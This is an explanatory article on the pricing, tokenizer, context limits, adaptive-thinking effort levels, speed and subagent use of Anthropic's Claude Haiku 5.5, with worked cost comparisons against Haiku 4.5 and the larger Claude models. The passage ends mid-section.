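# Claude Haiku 5.5: the price, performance and safety of Anthropic's small model

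## What Anthropic released and the terms needed to follow it

Anthropic, an American company, released Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026. It is a small language model, a program that generates text in reply to text or images, and is meant for high-volume work that needs quick answers, such as summarising documents, classifying requests and live customer support. It costs $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million tokens of output. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. These rates are a tenth of the list price of its predecessor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and apply to inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that length, each token costs five times as much.

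Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), and its developer documentation entry, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, both give the date as October 7. Some outlets reported the launch on October 8, including Android Authority, where Gangwar's *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (2026) said Anthropic had announced the model "today".

Most of the tasks Anthropic names for the model are short and repetitive, including summaries, classification, database queries and compaction (shortening a long conversation so that work on it can continue). Speed matters more for two other tasks, live support and operating a web browser. On its product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic recommends the larger Opus 5.5 for complex coding and knowledge work, and Sonnet 5.5 for well-scoped tasks.

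### Tokens, prompts and agents

Anthropic charges by the *token* and lists its prices in dollars per million tokens (MTok). A short common word is often one token, and a long or rare word is often several. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives about 2,500 tokens for an average 10-kilobyte web page, 25,000 for a large page of technical documentation and 125,000 for a research paper PDF. The web page figure works out to roughly four characters of English per token.

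A *tokenizer* is the program that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenizers can cut the same sentence differently. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, tests each new model with the request "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" (an SVG is a drawing written as code). Those nine words counted as 18 input tokens on Haiku 4.5 (Willison 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*) and 27 on Haiku 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). Nine words are too few to judge a tokenizer by, and Anthropic puts the increase for text in general at about 30%. A customer who moves from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 pays a tenth of the price per token but uses more tokens for the same text, so the bill falls by less than nine tenths.

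Developers reach the model through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. A shop, for example, might have its mail system send each customer email to Haiku 5.5 with the instruction to answer "refund", "delivery" or "other", and then forward the email to the right team. The shop pays for the tokens it sends and receives. People who use Anthropic's own Claude apps have a free account or a subscription instead of paying by the token.

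The *prompt* is everything sent to the model in one request. In the shop's case, that is the instruction and the email. In a longer exchange, it also includes the earlier conversation, any attached documents and descriptions of the tools the model may use, so a prompt can be far longer than anything a person typed. For example, Anthropic's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request, not counting the task itself.

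The *context window* is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one request. Haiku 5.5 has a context window of one million tokens (about 400 average web pages), up from 200,000 tokens (about 80 pages) for Haiku 4.5.

Input tokens are those in the prompt, and output tokens are those the model generates. They have separate prices because they take different amounts of computing. The hardware can process a prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. The model has to generate an answer one token at a time, with a separate pass through the model for each, because each token depends on the ones before it. Output therefore occupies the hardware for longer. The exact difference in cost varies with the model, the hardware and the length of the text, but Anthropic has charged five times as much for output as for input on every Haiku since 2024, and it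 charges the same multiple on the larger models it sells now. Because the ratio is so uniform, it looks like a pricing convention, although output does cost more to produce.

Whether the input or output rate matters more depends on the task. If Haiku 5.5 summarizes a 2,500-token web page in 200 tokens, the input costs 0.025 cents and the output 0.01 cents. Willison's 2025 pelican drawing, by contrast, used 18 input tokens and 1,513 output tokens, and almost all of its cost of about 0.76 cents was for output.

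An *agent* is a model that acts through tools over many steps. For example, an agent copying an order into a supplier's web form takes a screenshot, clicks on a field, types, and repeats these steps until the form is complete. Each step is a new request whose prompt normally includes a record of the earlier steps, so even a small task can use many tokens. A *subagent* is a model that receives one part of a larger job from another model. Anthropic describes Fable or Opus planning the work and giving subtasks to Haiku. To rename a function throughout a large program, Opus could identify the files that need the change, and several copies of Haiku could edit them at the same time.

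### Haiku's place in the Claude range

Anthropic sells its current models under four main names, and Haiku is the cheapest and fastest of them. These are the standard API prices in Anthropic's *Models overview*, with the release dates added:

| Model | Main use | Input, per MTok | Output, per MTok | Released (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Demanding reasoning, very long agent tasks | $8 | $40 | November 9 |
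| Claude Opus 5.5 | Long coding and knowledge work | $4 | $20 | September 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Balance of speed and capability | $2 | $10 | September 28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High-volume, quick tasks | $0.10 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.50 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | October 7 |

Anthropic released the three 5.5 models within about two weeks. Opus 5.5 came first, and Sonnet 5.5 followed six days later. Haiku 5.5 completed the set (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*).

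The top row has changed since Haiku 5.5 came out, when the current Fable model was Fable 5.1, at $10 and $50. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record the launch of Fable 5.2 on November 9 at $8 and $40. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported the 20% cut the same day. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities and prices as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations that have passed a verification programme. The table shows the prices of the three 5.5 models at Haiku's launch.

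The price gap between Haiku and Sonnet is much wider than it used to be. Just before the 5.5 models, Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5 per million input and output tokens, half as much as Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10. Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5, or a quarter as much once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The two 5.5 models use the same tokenizer, so these ratios also hold for a page of text. The wider gap strengthens the case for using Haiku for subagents. When Haiku cost half as much, a developer who split a job between the two models could lose much of the saving to the extra work of coordinating them and checking the results. At a twentieth of the price, there is far more room for that overhead.

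### Haiku prices since 2024

Until this release each new Haiku had cost more than the one before. Willison set out the sequence when Haiku 4.5 appeared, and a price list that Anthropic published in late 2025 has the same figures:

- Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024): $0.25 for input and $1.25 for output
- Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024): $0.80 and $4
- Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 15, 2025): $1 and $5

The list price rose fourfold in about a year and a half, with most of the increase in the first step. Customers also got more capable models. Anthropic's older product page, *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, reports that 3.5 Haiku beat Opus 3, the largest model of the previous generation, on many benchmarks. It also reports that Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4, a larger model then five months old, on coding and agent tasks. Haiku 4.5 was the first Haiku model that could reason before answering, and it raised the maximum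 answer length from 8,192 tokens to 64,000.

The Haiku line no longer offered a very cheap model for simple work. In 2025 Willison had hoped for one that could compete with the cheapest models from OpenAI and Google, which then cost between $0.05 and $0.075 per million input tokens, but he concluded that Haiku 4.5 "certainly isn't that". Anthropic kept selling the older Haikus at their old prices until 2026, when it retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19 and Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, according to its *Model deprecations*. From then until October 7, the lowest list price on Anthropic's own API was that of Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

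Haiku 5.5 reversed the trend. For prompts within the 100,000-token limit, it costs 40% of what Claude 3 Haiku did per token, the same price as GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Anthropic calls Haiku 5.5 its cheapest small model ever, which is true of the list prices for prompts within that limit. The rates for longer prompts are $0.50 and $2.50, twice those of Claude 3 Haiku but half those of Haiku 4.5.

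### Specifications and availability

Haiku 5.5 accepts text and images and produces text. Its answers can be up to 128,000 tokens long (about 50 average web pages), twice the limit of Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is also testing a limit of 300,000 tokens in its Batch API, which returns results later at a 50% discount. Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

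Anthropic says that Haiku 5.5's training data ends in June 2026 and that the model's knowledge is reliable up to that month. Haiku 4.5's knowledge was reliable only up to February 2025. To answer a question about anything after June 2026, Haiku 5.5 needs the relevant facts in the prompt or a search tool. This matters less for a model that mostly sorts and condenses text supplied by the customer than for one that people consult for facts.

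Haiku 5.5 has the same context window (one million tokens), maximum answer length (128,000 tokens) and knowledge cutoff (June 2026) as the larger Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. This is new for the Haiku line, because Haiku 4.5 had a fifth of Sonnet 5's context window and a knowledge cutoff almost a year earlier. Developers can therefore choose between the current models on price, speed and quality of work.

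Developers can use Haiku 5.5 on five platforms:

- Anthropic's own Claude API
- Claude Platform on AWS
- Amazon Bedrock
- Google Cloud
- Microsoft Foundry

On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of the Google Cloud service, the cloud company bills customers and sets its own regional prices and retirement dates. The model is also available in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and in the Claude apps on the web, iOS and Android, where users on every plan, including the free one, can select it.

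Anthropic has promised not to retire Haiku 5.5 before October 7, 2027, exactly one year after its release, and may keep it available longer. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Once a model is retired, requests to it fail. In late November 2026, Anthropic listed Haiku 5.5 as "active", meaning that it fully supports and recommends the model.

Haiku 4.5 had the same status, although its guaranteed period had ended on October 15. Anthropic had announced retirement dates for the other two models of its generation, November 30 for Sonnet 4.5 and January 22, 2027 for Opus 4.5, but none for Haiku 4.5. Customers could so still compare the old and new Haiku on their own tasks before deciding whether to switch.

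## What a request costs, and how much less than with Haiku 4.5

A customer who wants to compare the two Haikus on cost can start from a short formula:

cost of a request = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The output includes any reasoning the model does before it answers. On Haiku 5.5 both prices depend on the length of the prompt, and both halve if the customer can wait for the results:

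| Prompt length | Input, per MTok | Output, per MTok | Batch input, per MTok | Batch output, per MTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| Over 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $1.25 |

A request with 10,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs $0.001 for the input and $0.0002 for the output, so a thousand such requests cost $1.20.

### The step at 100,000 tokens

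Once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges the higher prices on the whole request. A prompt of 100,000 tokens costs $0.010, and a prompt of 100,001 tokens costs $0.050. The price of 1,000 output tokens also rises, from $0.0005 to $0.0025. If the higher prices applied only to tokens above the threshold, as income tax brackets usually work, the extra prompt token would add $0.0000005.

A prompt just over 100,000 tokens costs as much as five prompts of 100,000 tokens each, so it is worth trimming a prompt that is only slightly over the threshold. Cutting 2,000 tokens from a prompt of 101,000 lowers the input cost from 5.05 cents to 0.99 cents.

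Anthropic counts every input token towards the limit, including cached text from earlier requests, which it bills at the lower cache-read price. The length of the answer does not count, but in a conversation each answer becomes part of the next prompt, so a long exchange can exceed the limit even if no one sends a long document. This does not change the price of earlier requests.

This matters most for agents, because their prompts grow with every step. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and each step adds another 5,000, so the twentieth prompt is 100,000 tokens long. Leaving aside output and caching, the first twenty steps cost 10.5 cents and the next ten cost about 64 cents. Compacting the history shortly before the prompt passes 100,000 tokens would keep the agent at the lower prices, and the extra request would cost about a cent.

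Haiku 5.5 is the only current Claude model whose price per token depends on the length of the request. On the larger models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. Haiku 4.5 also had one input price and one output price across its smaller context window.

Splitting a long document can avoid the higher prices. Aleinikov (2026), a cloud engineer, found in *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* that dividing a 150,000-token document into two parts cuts the cost of summarising it by a factor of about 4.7. The price per token falls by a factor of exactly five, so the divided job must use slightly more tokens, perhaps for repeated instructions or a second summary.

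Splitting suits a batch of unrelated customer reviews, since the model can handle each one alone. It suits a contract less well, because a definition in the first half may govern a clause in the second, and the model would process them separately.

### Half price for work that can wait

The batch discount applies to input and output at both price levels. It suits jobs that don't need an immediate answer, such as labelling an archive of old support tickets, but not live customer chat.

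Even with the batch discount, input in a long prompt costs $0.25 per million tokens, two and a half times the $0.10 charged for a short prompt answered immediately. A customer who can split documents into short prompts and wait for the results pays $0.05.

Haiku 4.5 had the same batch discount. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, a rate card from August 2026, lists its batch prices as $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, half the standard rates. Switching to Haiku 5.5 therefore saves the same percentage for a customer who uses batches with both models as for one who uses them with neither. A customer who moves from immediate answers on Haiku 4.5 to batches on Haiku 5.5 saves more, but part of that saving was already available with Haiku 4.5.

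Customers who require Anthropic to process their Haiku 5.5 requests only in the United States pay 10% more on every token price, at both levels. Anthropic's API does not offer this option for Haiku 4.5.

### What the new tokenizer does to the bill

The 30% increase in tokens is approximate and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, varies with the content. Willison ran one long prompt through both tokenizers and got about 1.25 times as many tokens from the new one, which he called "a hidden price increase".

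Anthropic's price list also gives the size of some standard tool descriptions under both tokenizers. The description of the text editor tool takes 745 tokens on older models and 974 on newer ones, an increase of 31%. The description of the tool that runs commands on a computer goes from 244 tokens to 325, an increase of 33%. These short technical texts may not be typical of what customers send, but both increases are close to the 30% figure.

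Multiplying the new prices by 1.3, Anthropic's ratio, makes them comparable with Haiku 4.5's for the same text. In a request with a short prompt, text that Haiku 4.5 counts as a million tokens then costs $0.13 as input and $0.65 as output, down from $1 and $5. That is a saving of 87%, compared with 90% at list prices. With a long prompt, the same text costs $0.65 and $3.25, a saving of 35%, compared with 50% at list prices. With Willison's ratio, the savings are 87.5% and 37.5%.

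The tokenizer makes bills 30% higher than the list prices alone would suggest, whether prompts are short or long. This makes little difference to customers with short prompts, because their price has fallen to a tenth of the old one and the increase adds back only 3% of the old price. The difference is considerable for customers with long prompts, whose price has fallen to half, since the increase adds back 15%.

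Because of the new tokenizer, the higher prices also start at a shorter length of text. A text that comes to 100,000 tokens on Haiku 5.5 came to about 77,000 on Haiku 4.5, or 80,000 at Willison's ratio. A customer whose prompts came to 90,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 might expect to pay the lower prices but would pay the higher ones. Anthropic advises customers to recount their prompts for the new model, and its API can return the count before the customer sends the request.

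Developers often limit output tokens to keep costs down, and these limits need checking too. A limit that was just large enough on Haiku 4.5 may cut off an equivalent answer on Haiku 5.5. Reasoning also counts towards the limit, so the model can use up a small allowance before it starts its answer. The customer then pays for the reasoning and has to send the request again.

### The same requests on both models

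The comparison below assumes that both models give the same answer and that all text takes 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5. It uses standard prices, without batch processing or caching.

| Request as Haiku 4.5 counts it | Same request on Haiku 5.5 | Cost on Haiku 4.5 | Cost on Haiku 5.5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 input, 500 output | 26,000 input, 650 output | $0.0225 | $0.0029 | 87% |
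| 80,000 input, 1,000 output | 104,000 input, 1,300 output | $0.0850 | $0.0553 | 35% |
| 150,000 input, 1,000 output | 195,000 input, 1,300 output | $0.1550 | $0.1008 | 35% |

The smallest request might be a question about a medium-sized report. On Haiku 4.5, the input costs 2 cents and the output 0.25 cents. On Haiku 5.5, the input costs 0.26 cents and the output about 0.03 cents. A million of these requests would cost about $2,900 on Haiku 5.5, compared with $22,500 on Haiku 4.5.

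For the request of 150,000 tokens, the input cost falls from 15 cents to 9.75 cents and the output cost from 0.5 cents to about 0.33 cents. If the customer could split the prompt into two equal parts, each would have 97,500 tokens with the new tokenizer, and the whole job would cost about 2 cents. Each part would then have room for only 2,500 tokens of repeated instructions.

With a 30% increase, the 80,000-token request becomes 104,000 tokens and costs 5.5 cents. With Willison's 25%, it would be exactly 100,000 tokens and cost 1.1 cents. Near 100,000 tokens, a small difference in how a text divides into tokens can change the bill fivefold, so a general estimate of the increase can't replace counting the text's tokens.

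These percentages do not depend on the mix of input and output, because Anthropic cut both prices by the same proportion. A short prompt with a long answer costs 87% less, and so does a longer prompt with a one-word answer, as long as the prompt stays within the limit and the new model does no extra reasoning.

### How 90%, 50% and 75% fit together

According to Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less to run than Haiku 4.5 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, 50% less for longer prompts, and around 75% less on average.

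The 90% and 50% figures compare list prices per token without accounting for the tokenizer. *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) and Riley both reported that the 75% figure does account for it. Both also cited Anthropic's statement that about 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5 had prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

An average saving of 75% looks low when so many prompts are short. If nine requests in ten save 90% and the tenth saves 50%, the mean saving is 86%. The new tokenizer reduces those savings to 87% and 35%, and the mean to about 82%. For the mean to be 75%, about 23% of requests would have to be above the new threshold, which is 77,000 tokens on the old count. Only about 10% were above 100,000 tokens on that count, so the other 13% would have to be between 77,000 and 100,000. It would be odd for that narrow range to hold more requests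 than the range from 100,000 to 200,000.

An average over spending fits better. Long prompts cost more each, so they make up a larger part of the bill than of the number of requests. Let *w* be the share of the old bill that came from prompts above the new line. The saving on the whole bill, in per cent, is then

87 × (1 − *w*) + 35 × *w* = 87 − 52 × *w*

Setting this equal to 75 gives *w* = 12/52, or about 23%. On this reading, about 23 cents of every dollar customers spent on Haiku 4.5 went to prompts that would now fall above the line.

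That share is an inference from the published percentages, not a figure from Anthropic, and it depends on the assumptions. At Willison's ratio it is 25%. If "around 75%" means anything from 73% to 77%, the share is between about 19% and 27%.

The result is plausible once caching is taken into account. If a tenth of requests made up 23% of the bill, the average long request cost about 2.7 times as much as the average short one. A prompt of 100,000 tokens with nothing cached cost 10 cents on Haiku 4.5. If the average long request cost that much, the average short one would have cost nearly 4 cents, enough to pay for 37,000 tokens of input, which is a lot for a model that customers use to sort emails and summarise web pages. But many long prompts are probably conversations in which most of the text is already cached, and cached text cost only a tenth of the normal price to read on Haiku 4.5,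 so those requests would have cost far less than 10 cents.

It is also unclear what Anthropic counted. Kanchwala and Riley both wrote that the new model uses "slightly more tokens per task", but 30% is more than a slight increase. Tokens per task can rise by less than tokens per text if the model finishes a job in fewer words or steps. If Anthropic measured whole tasks, long prompts could have made up more than 23% of the old bill. The share would be 37.5% if token use did not increase at all.

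For an individual customer, the formula is more useful than the average. A company that only classifies emails has no long prompts and can expect to save 87%. One that spends half its Haiku budget on long documents would save 61%, and one that spends all of it on them would save 35%. Large customers may also have negotiated discounts on either model, which would change their savings.

### Requests that save less

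Some charges did not fall with the token prices. Anthropic charges $10 for every 1,000 web searches a model makes, in addition to the tokens in the search results. One search costs a cent, as much as 100,000 input tokens on Haiku 5.5. A request with one search, 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens on the old count costs 2.25 cents on Haiku 4.5 and about 1.16 cents on Haiku 5.5, a saving of 48%. The search fee is most of the remaining cost. Anthropic's hosted service for running agents also charges $0.08 for each hour that an agent is active, as much as 800,000 input tokens at Haiku's lower input price.

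The saving is smaller for large images than for text because Haiku 5.5 processes them in more detail. Haiku 4.5 shrinks any image whose long side exceeds 1,568 pixels, while Haiku 5.5 accepts up to 2,576 pixels. Anthropic's example is a 2,000 by 1,500 pixel image, which takes about 2.5 times as many tokens on Haiku 5.5. That image costs 75% less than on Haiku 4.5 in a short prompt, but about 25% more in a prompt over 100,000 tokens.

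About 25 images of this size bring a prompt to the threshold, even with almost no text. On Haiku 4.5, the same images took up fewer than 40,000 tokens. An agent that works from screenshots and keeps them all in its history could reach the threshold within a single task. Customers who don't need the extra detail can scale down the images before sending them.

The cost of reasoning is harder to predict. Anthropic bills reasoning as output, as its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* explains. Haiku 4.5 reasoned only when the developer asked it to, while Haiku 5.5 reasons by default but can skip it on simple requests.

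Reasoning reduces the saving most, in proportion, on very small tasks. Suppose a company classifies a million emails, each with 300 input tokens and 5 output tokens on the old count. The job would cost $325 with Haiku 4.5 and about $42 with Haiku 5.5 if it answered without reasoning. Reasoning for 200 tokens per email would add $100 and reduce the saving from 87% to 56%. At about 565 tokens of reasoning per email, the two models would cost the same. For the request of 20,000 input tokens in the earlier table, Haiku 5.5 would have to produce about 39,000 tokens of reasoning to cancel the saving.

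Willison's request for a pelican drawing cost about 0.76 cents on Haiku 4.5 and 0.0936 cents on Haiku 5.5 at its lowest effort setting, which is 88% less. At the highest setting, Haiku 5.5 produced 67,647 output tokens and the drawing cost 3.38 cents, more than four times as much as on Haiku 4.5. That drawing was also far better, so the two costs are not directly comparable. Haiku 5.5 would have cost less than Haiku 4.5 on this request if it had used fewer than about 15,000 output tokens.

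In a conversation, the customer can pay for the same reasoning more than once. Haiku 5.5 keeps its reasoning from earlier turns in the prompt, where it counts as input each time, while Haiku 4.5 keeps only the reasoning from the latest turn. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens in each of ten turns, that reasoning costs 0.5 cents. Sending it back with every later turn adds 45,000 input tokens, which cost 0.45 cents at the lower price. It also brings the conversation closer to the 100,000-token line. Developers can have the API remove the older reasoning.

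## Speed, thinking effort and sharing work with larger models

Reasoning makes a response slower and more expensive, because the model has to generate it before answering. Developers who wanted Haiku 4.5 to reason had to set a budget for it, such as 8,000 tokens. Haiku 5.5 rejects requests that contain such a budget and instead uses what Anthropic calls *adaptive thinking*, in which the model determines for each request whether to reason and for how long. Developers can still steer it towards more or less reasoning.

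### How adaptive thinking works

Every request has an effort level of low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) or max. The default is medium for Haiku 5.5 and high for Sonnet 5.5. The API writes the level into the prompt, so the model processes it together with the instructions and documents.

The model then assesses how complex the request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. It may answer a simple factual question at once but work through a difficult bug first. When it uses tools, it can also reason after each result. Most of the reasoning usually comes right after a new instruction from the user. The model can skip reasoning on later requests that only process a tool's result, even at max effort.

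Customers pay for the model's reasoning, but the API leaves it out of the response by default. Developers can ask for a summary at no extra charge. In one of Anthropic's examples, a request with 25 input tokens produced 348 output tokens, 312 of which were reasoning. At Haiku's lower price, that output would cost 0.0174 cents, about nine-tenths of it for reasoning. The API reports the number of reasoning tokens separately, so developers can check how much of their bill comes from reasoning.

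Effort does not set a fixed amount of reasoning. The only hard limit is the cap on total output for each request. An agent sends a new request at every step, so the cap does not limit the cost of a whole job.

Anthropic's *Effort* gives separate advice for Haiku 5.5 at each level:

| Level | How much the model reasons | Recommended use on Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As little as possible, and not at all on simple tasks | Chat, short tool tasks, simple high-volume requests |
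| Medium (default) | Moderately, and sometimes not at all on simple requests | Most work, including coding by agents |
| High | On most requests that benefit from it | Knowledge work, longer agent tasks, strict instructions |
| Xhigh | More often and at greater length than at high | Only where the customer's own tests show better results |
| Max | With no constraint on length | Only where the customer's own tests show better results |

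The effort setting affects all of the model's output, including answers and tool calls. At low effort, the model makes fewer tool calls and tends to combine several operations into one. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in Claude Code, effort also changes how many files the model reads, how much it checks and how far it gets before it returns to the user. This makes low effort riskier for agents than for single questions. Anthropic warns that with long agent prompts, Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

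### Turning reasoning off

Anthropic's documentation shows that developers can turn reasoning off on Haiku 5.5 at low, medium and high effort. The API returns an error only if they try it at xhigh or max. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, in the Amazon Bedrock documentation, gives the same rule. Willison wrote on launch day that the new Haiku "doesn't let you disable reasoning", which is true of Opus 5.5 but not of Haiku 5.5.

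The migration guide also implies that developers can turn reasoning off. It warns that Haiku 5.5 rejects a *prefill*, an opening that the developer writes for the model to continue, "even with thinking turned off". Some developers used prefills to make Haiku 4.5 answer in a fixed format. For classification, Anthropic suggests a tool that accepts only the permitted labels. If the developer requires this tool call, Haiku 5.5 makes it without reasoning first, which also keeps the cost of each label low.

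On several Claude models, adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message discourages reasoning, but Anthropic says this doesn't work reliably on Haiku 5.5 and recommends a lower effort level instead.

Changing the effort level for a whole request mid-conversation can be expensive, because the level is part of the prompt and a new value can make the stored text unusable. For a 50,000-token history, reading the stored text costs 0.05 cents on Haiku 5.5, while processing and storing it again costs 0.625 cents. Anthropic is testing a way to change the effort level for a single message without losing the stored text, but it works only while reasoning is on.

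### What higher effort costs and gains

Willison's pelican drawing took 7 seconds at low effort and 5 minutes 9 seconds at max, which was about 44 times as long and cost 36 times as much. Every level above low produced a good bicycle frame, so medium effort was enough for that part of the picture.

The max drawing also shows why Anthropic tells customers to compare Haiku at xhigh and max with Sonnet 5.5. The drawing cost 3.38 cents, which would buy about 3,400 tokens from Sonnet. Willison's low-effort drawing used fewer than 1,900 tokens, so Sonnet might well have finished a good drawing for less money and much sooner than Haiku did at max.

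How much a model gains from extra effort depends on the task. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic's larger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored about 53% at low effort for $0.30 a question and about 61% at max effort for $2.23. The last step up to max raised the cost by 46% and the score by half a point, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On the 50 hardest tasks of a coding test called FrontierCode, Fable 5 went from 11.5% at low to 30.9% at max, for about 3.5 times the cost. Haiku's scores may change differently with effort, and a customer can find out only by running the same tasks at several effort levels.

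### How fast Haiku 5.5 is

Anthropic calls Haiku 5.5 its "fastest model to date". Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* that, according to a footnote, the claim compares every model at its standard speed. Opus models are faster than Haiku when they run in Fast Mode, an option that speeds them up. Anthropic's comparison of its current models rates Haiku's response time as "fastest", Sonnet's as "fast" and Opus's as "moderate", without giving times.

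Willison's test gives a rough measure of speed. The drawing made at max effort used 67,647 output tokens in 309 seconds, or about 219 tokens per second. The low-effort drawing took 7 seconds and, based on its price, used about 1,870 output tokens, or about 267 per second. Both figures include the delay before the first token.

Haiku 4.5 generated 113.9 tokens per second with reasoning on, according to Dataconomy's *Claude 4.5 Haiku (Reasoning)*, which used April 2026 data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Haiku 5.5 generated about twice as many tokens per second in Willison's test, but its tokens are smaller, so it produced text only about 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. Two drawings on launch day are weak evidence of the model's general speed, which varies with the load on Anthropic's servers, but Haiku 5.5 is probably clearly faster than Haiku 4.5.

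A model that generates text faster can still take longer to answer. At these speeds, Haiku 4.5 takes about 0.9 seconds to write a 100-token reply without reasoning. The same reply is about 130 tokens on Haiku 5.5, which writes it in 0.6 seconds, using the slower of the two measurements. If Haiku 5.5 reasons for more than about 60 tokens first, it takes longer than Haiku 4.5. A developer who moves a chat service from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 and leaves the effort at medium could therefore make the service slower.

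At launch, Anthropic published a customer's speed result but no response times of its own. The customer, Asana, makes project management software and tested Haiku 5.5 in AI Teammates, an agent that sorts bug reports, sets up projects and searches for overdue work. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes an Asana engineer as saying that tasks took over 30% less time and each step of the agent ran up to 2.5 times faster than with "the model we use today", which Asana did not name. The result shows that Haiku suited Asana's agent, but not how it compares with any particular competitor.

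The gap between Asana's two figures is typical of agents. A step that runs 2.5 times faster takes 60% less time. If every step had improved that much and the number of steps had stayed the same, a 30% shorter task would mean the model accounted for only half of the original time. The other half would be work that a faster model can't speed up, such as searching a database. Most steps probably gained less, since Asana's figure is "up to" 2.5 times.

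### The jobs it is meant for

Many of the jobs Anthropic recommends for Haiku 5.5 need little output. *Routing* means reading a request and choosing which team, program or larger model should handle it. *Extraction* means pulling particular facts, such as names and amounts, out of a document. Both resemble classification, because the answer is short, the instructions stay the same, and a company may need millions of answers. It makes sense to start these jobs with low effort or no reasoning.

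The summary of a compacted conversation is longer than a label, and a mistake in it can do more damage, because whatever it omits is missing from all the later work.

Response time matters most for voice agents and assistants inside apps. It also matters in browser work such as filling in forms or moving data between programs, where the agent can't take its next step until the model responds. Saving one second per step shortens a 40-step task by 40 seconds. Unlike Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5 supports Anthropic's tool for tasks inside web pages.

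In coding, Anthropic recommends Haiku for direct edits and for small, specific changes across many files. These jobs suit subagents because a larger model can describe each change precisely and then check the result.

### Giving parts of a job to Haiku

Anthropic already promoted this arrangement in 2025, with Sonnet 4.5 planning the job and several copies of Haiku 4.5 doing the parts. The larger model reads enough of the material to divide the job, then writes a separate prompt for each part. Each copy of Haiku returns a result, which the larger model checks and combines with the others. The copies run at the same time, so their stage takes only as long as the slowest copy.

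Suppose Opus 5.5 plans the renaming of a function in 40 files. The token counts below are illustrative, and the prices are standard ones without caching:

| Stage | Opus plans, Haiku edits | Opus does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Plan (30,000 input, 3,000 output) | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| 40 edits (8,000 input and 1,500 output each) | $0.06 | $2.48 |
| Opus reads the 40 changes (1,000 tokens each) | $0.16 | none |
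| Total | $0.40 | $2.66 |

The saving is 85%, and most of the remaining cost is for Opus. Reading the changes costs more than twice as much as making them. To reduce the bill further, the developer would have to shorten the plan or the review, for example by running the program's tests and having Opus read only the changes that fail them.

The instructions for each copy should also be short. A larger model can reread its own stored conversation cheaply, but Haiku can't, because only the model that processed the text can reuse the stored version. Rereading stored text with Sonnet 5.5 now costs $0.10 per million tokens, the same as new input to Haiku in a short prompt. Passing Sonnet's whole conversation to Haiku therefore saves nothing on the first reading, and if the conversation is over 100,000 tokens, Haiku's input costs five times as much as Sonnet's.

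Slow subagents can also add to the cost. Prompts stay stored for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the request. If Opus waits longer than that for its subagents, it has to process the conversation again at 1.25 times the normal input price, as Martin explains. For 100,000 tokens, that costs 50 cents, the same as five million tokens of Haiku input. Developers can store the text for an hour instead, at twice the normal input price.

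### Trying Haiku first

A customer can also send every task to Haiku and pass only the failures to Sonnet 5.5. The cost, as a share of using Sonnet for everything, is

Haiku's attempt + the check + the share of tasks that Sonnet repeats

With short prompts, Haiku's price is a twentieth of Sonnet's. If both models use the same number of tokens, checking is free and Haiku succeeds on 80% of tasks, trying Haiku first and sending its failures to Sonnet costs 0.05 + 0 + 0.20, or 25% of the cost of using Sonnet alone. With equal token use and free checking, this method saves money whenever Haiku succeeds on more than 5% of tasks.

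The assumption about tokens matters little at this price. If Haiku needed twice as many tokens as Sonnet, the total would rise only to 30% of the cost of using Sonnet alone, and Haiku would have to use 16 times as many to cancel the saving. Sorting the tasks in advance would save little more. If the customer knew which fifth of the tasks were too hard for Haiku and sent them straight to Sonnet, the total would be 24%. When Haiku cost half as much as Sonnet, trying it first would have cost 70% at the same success rate and token counts.

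Checking is a much bigger problem. These are the totals for an 80% success rate under different conditions, as percentages of the cost of using Sonnet throughout:

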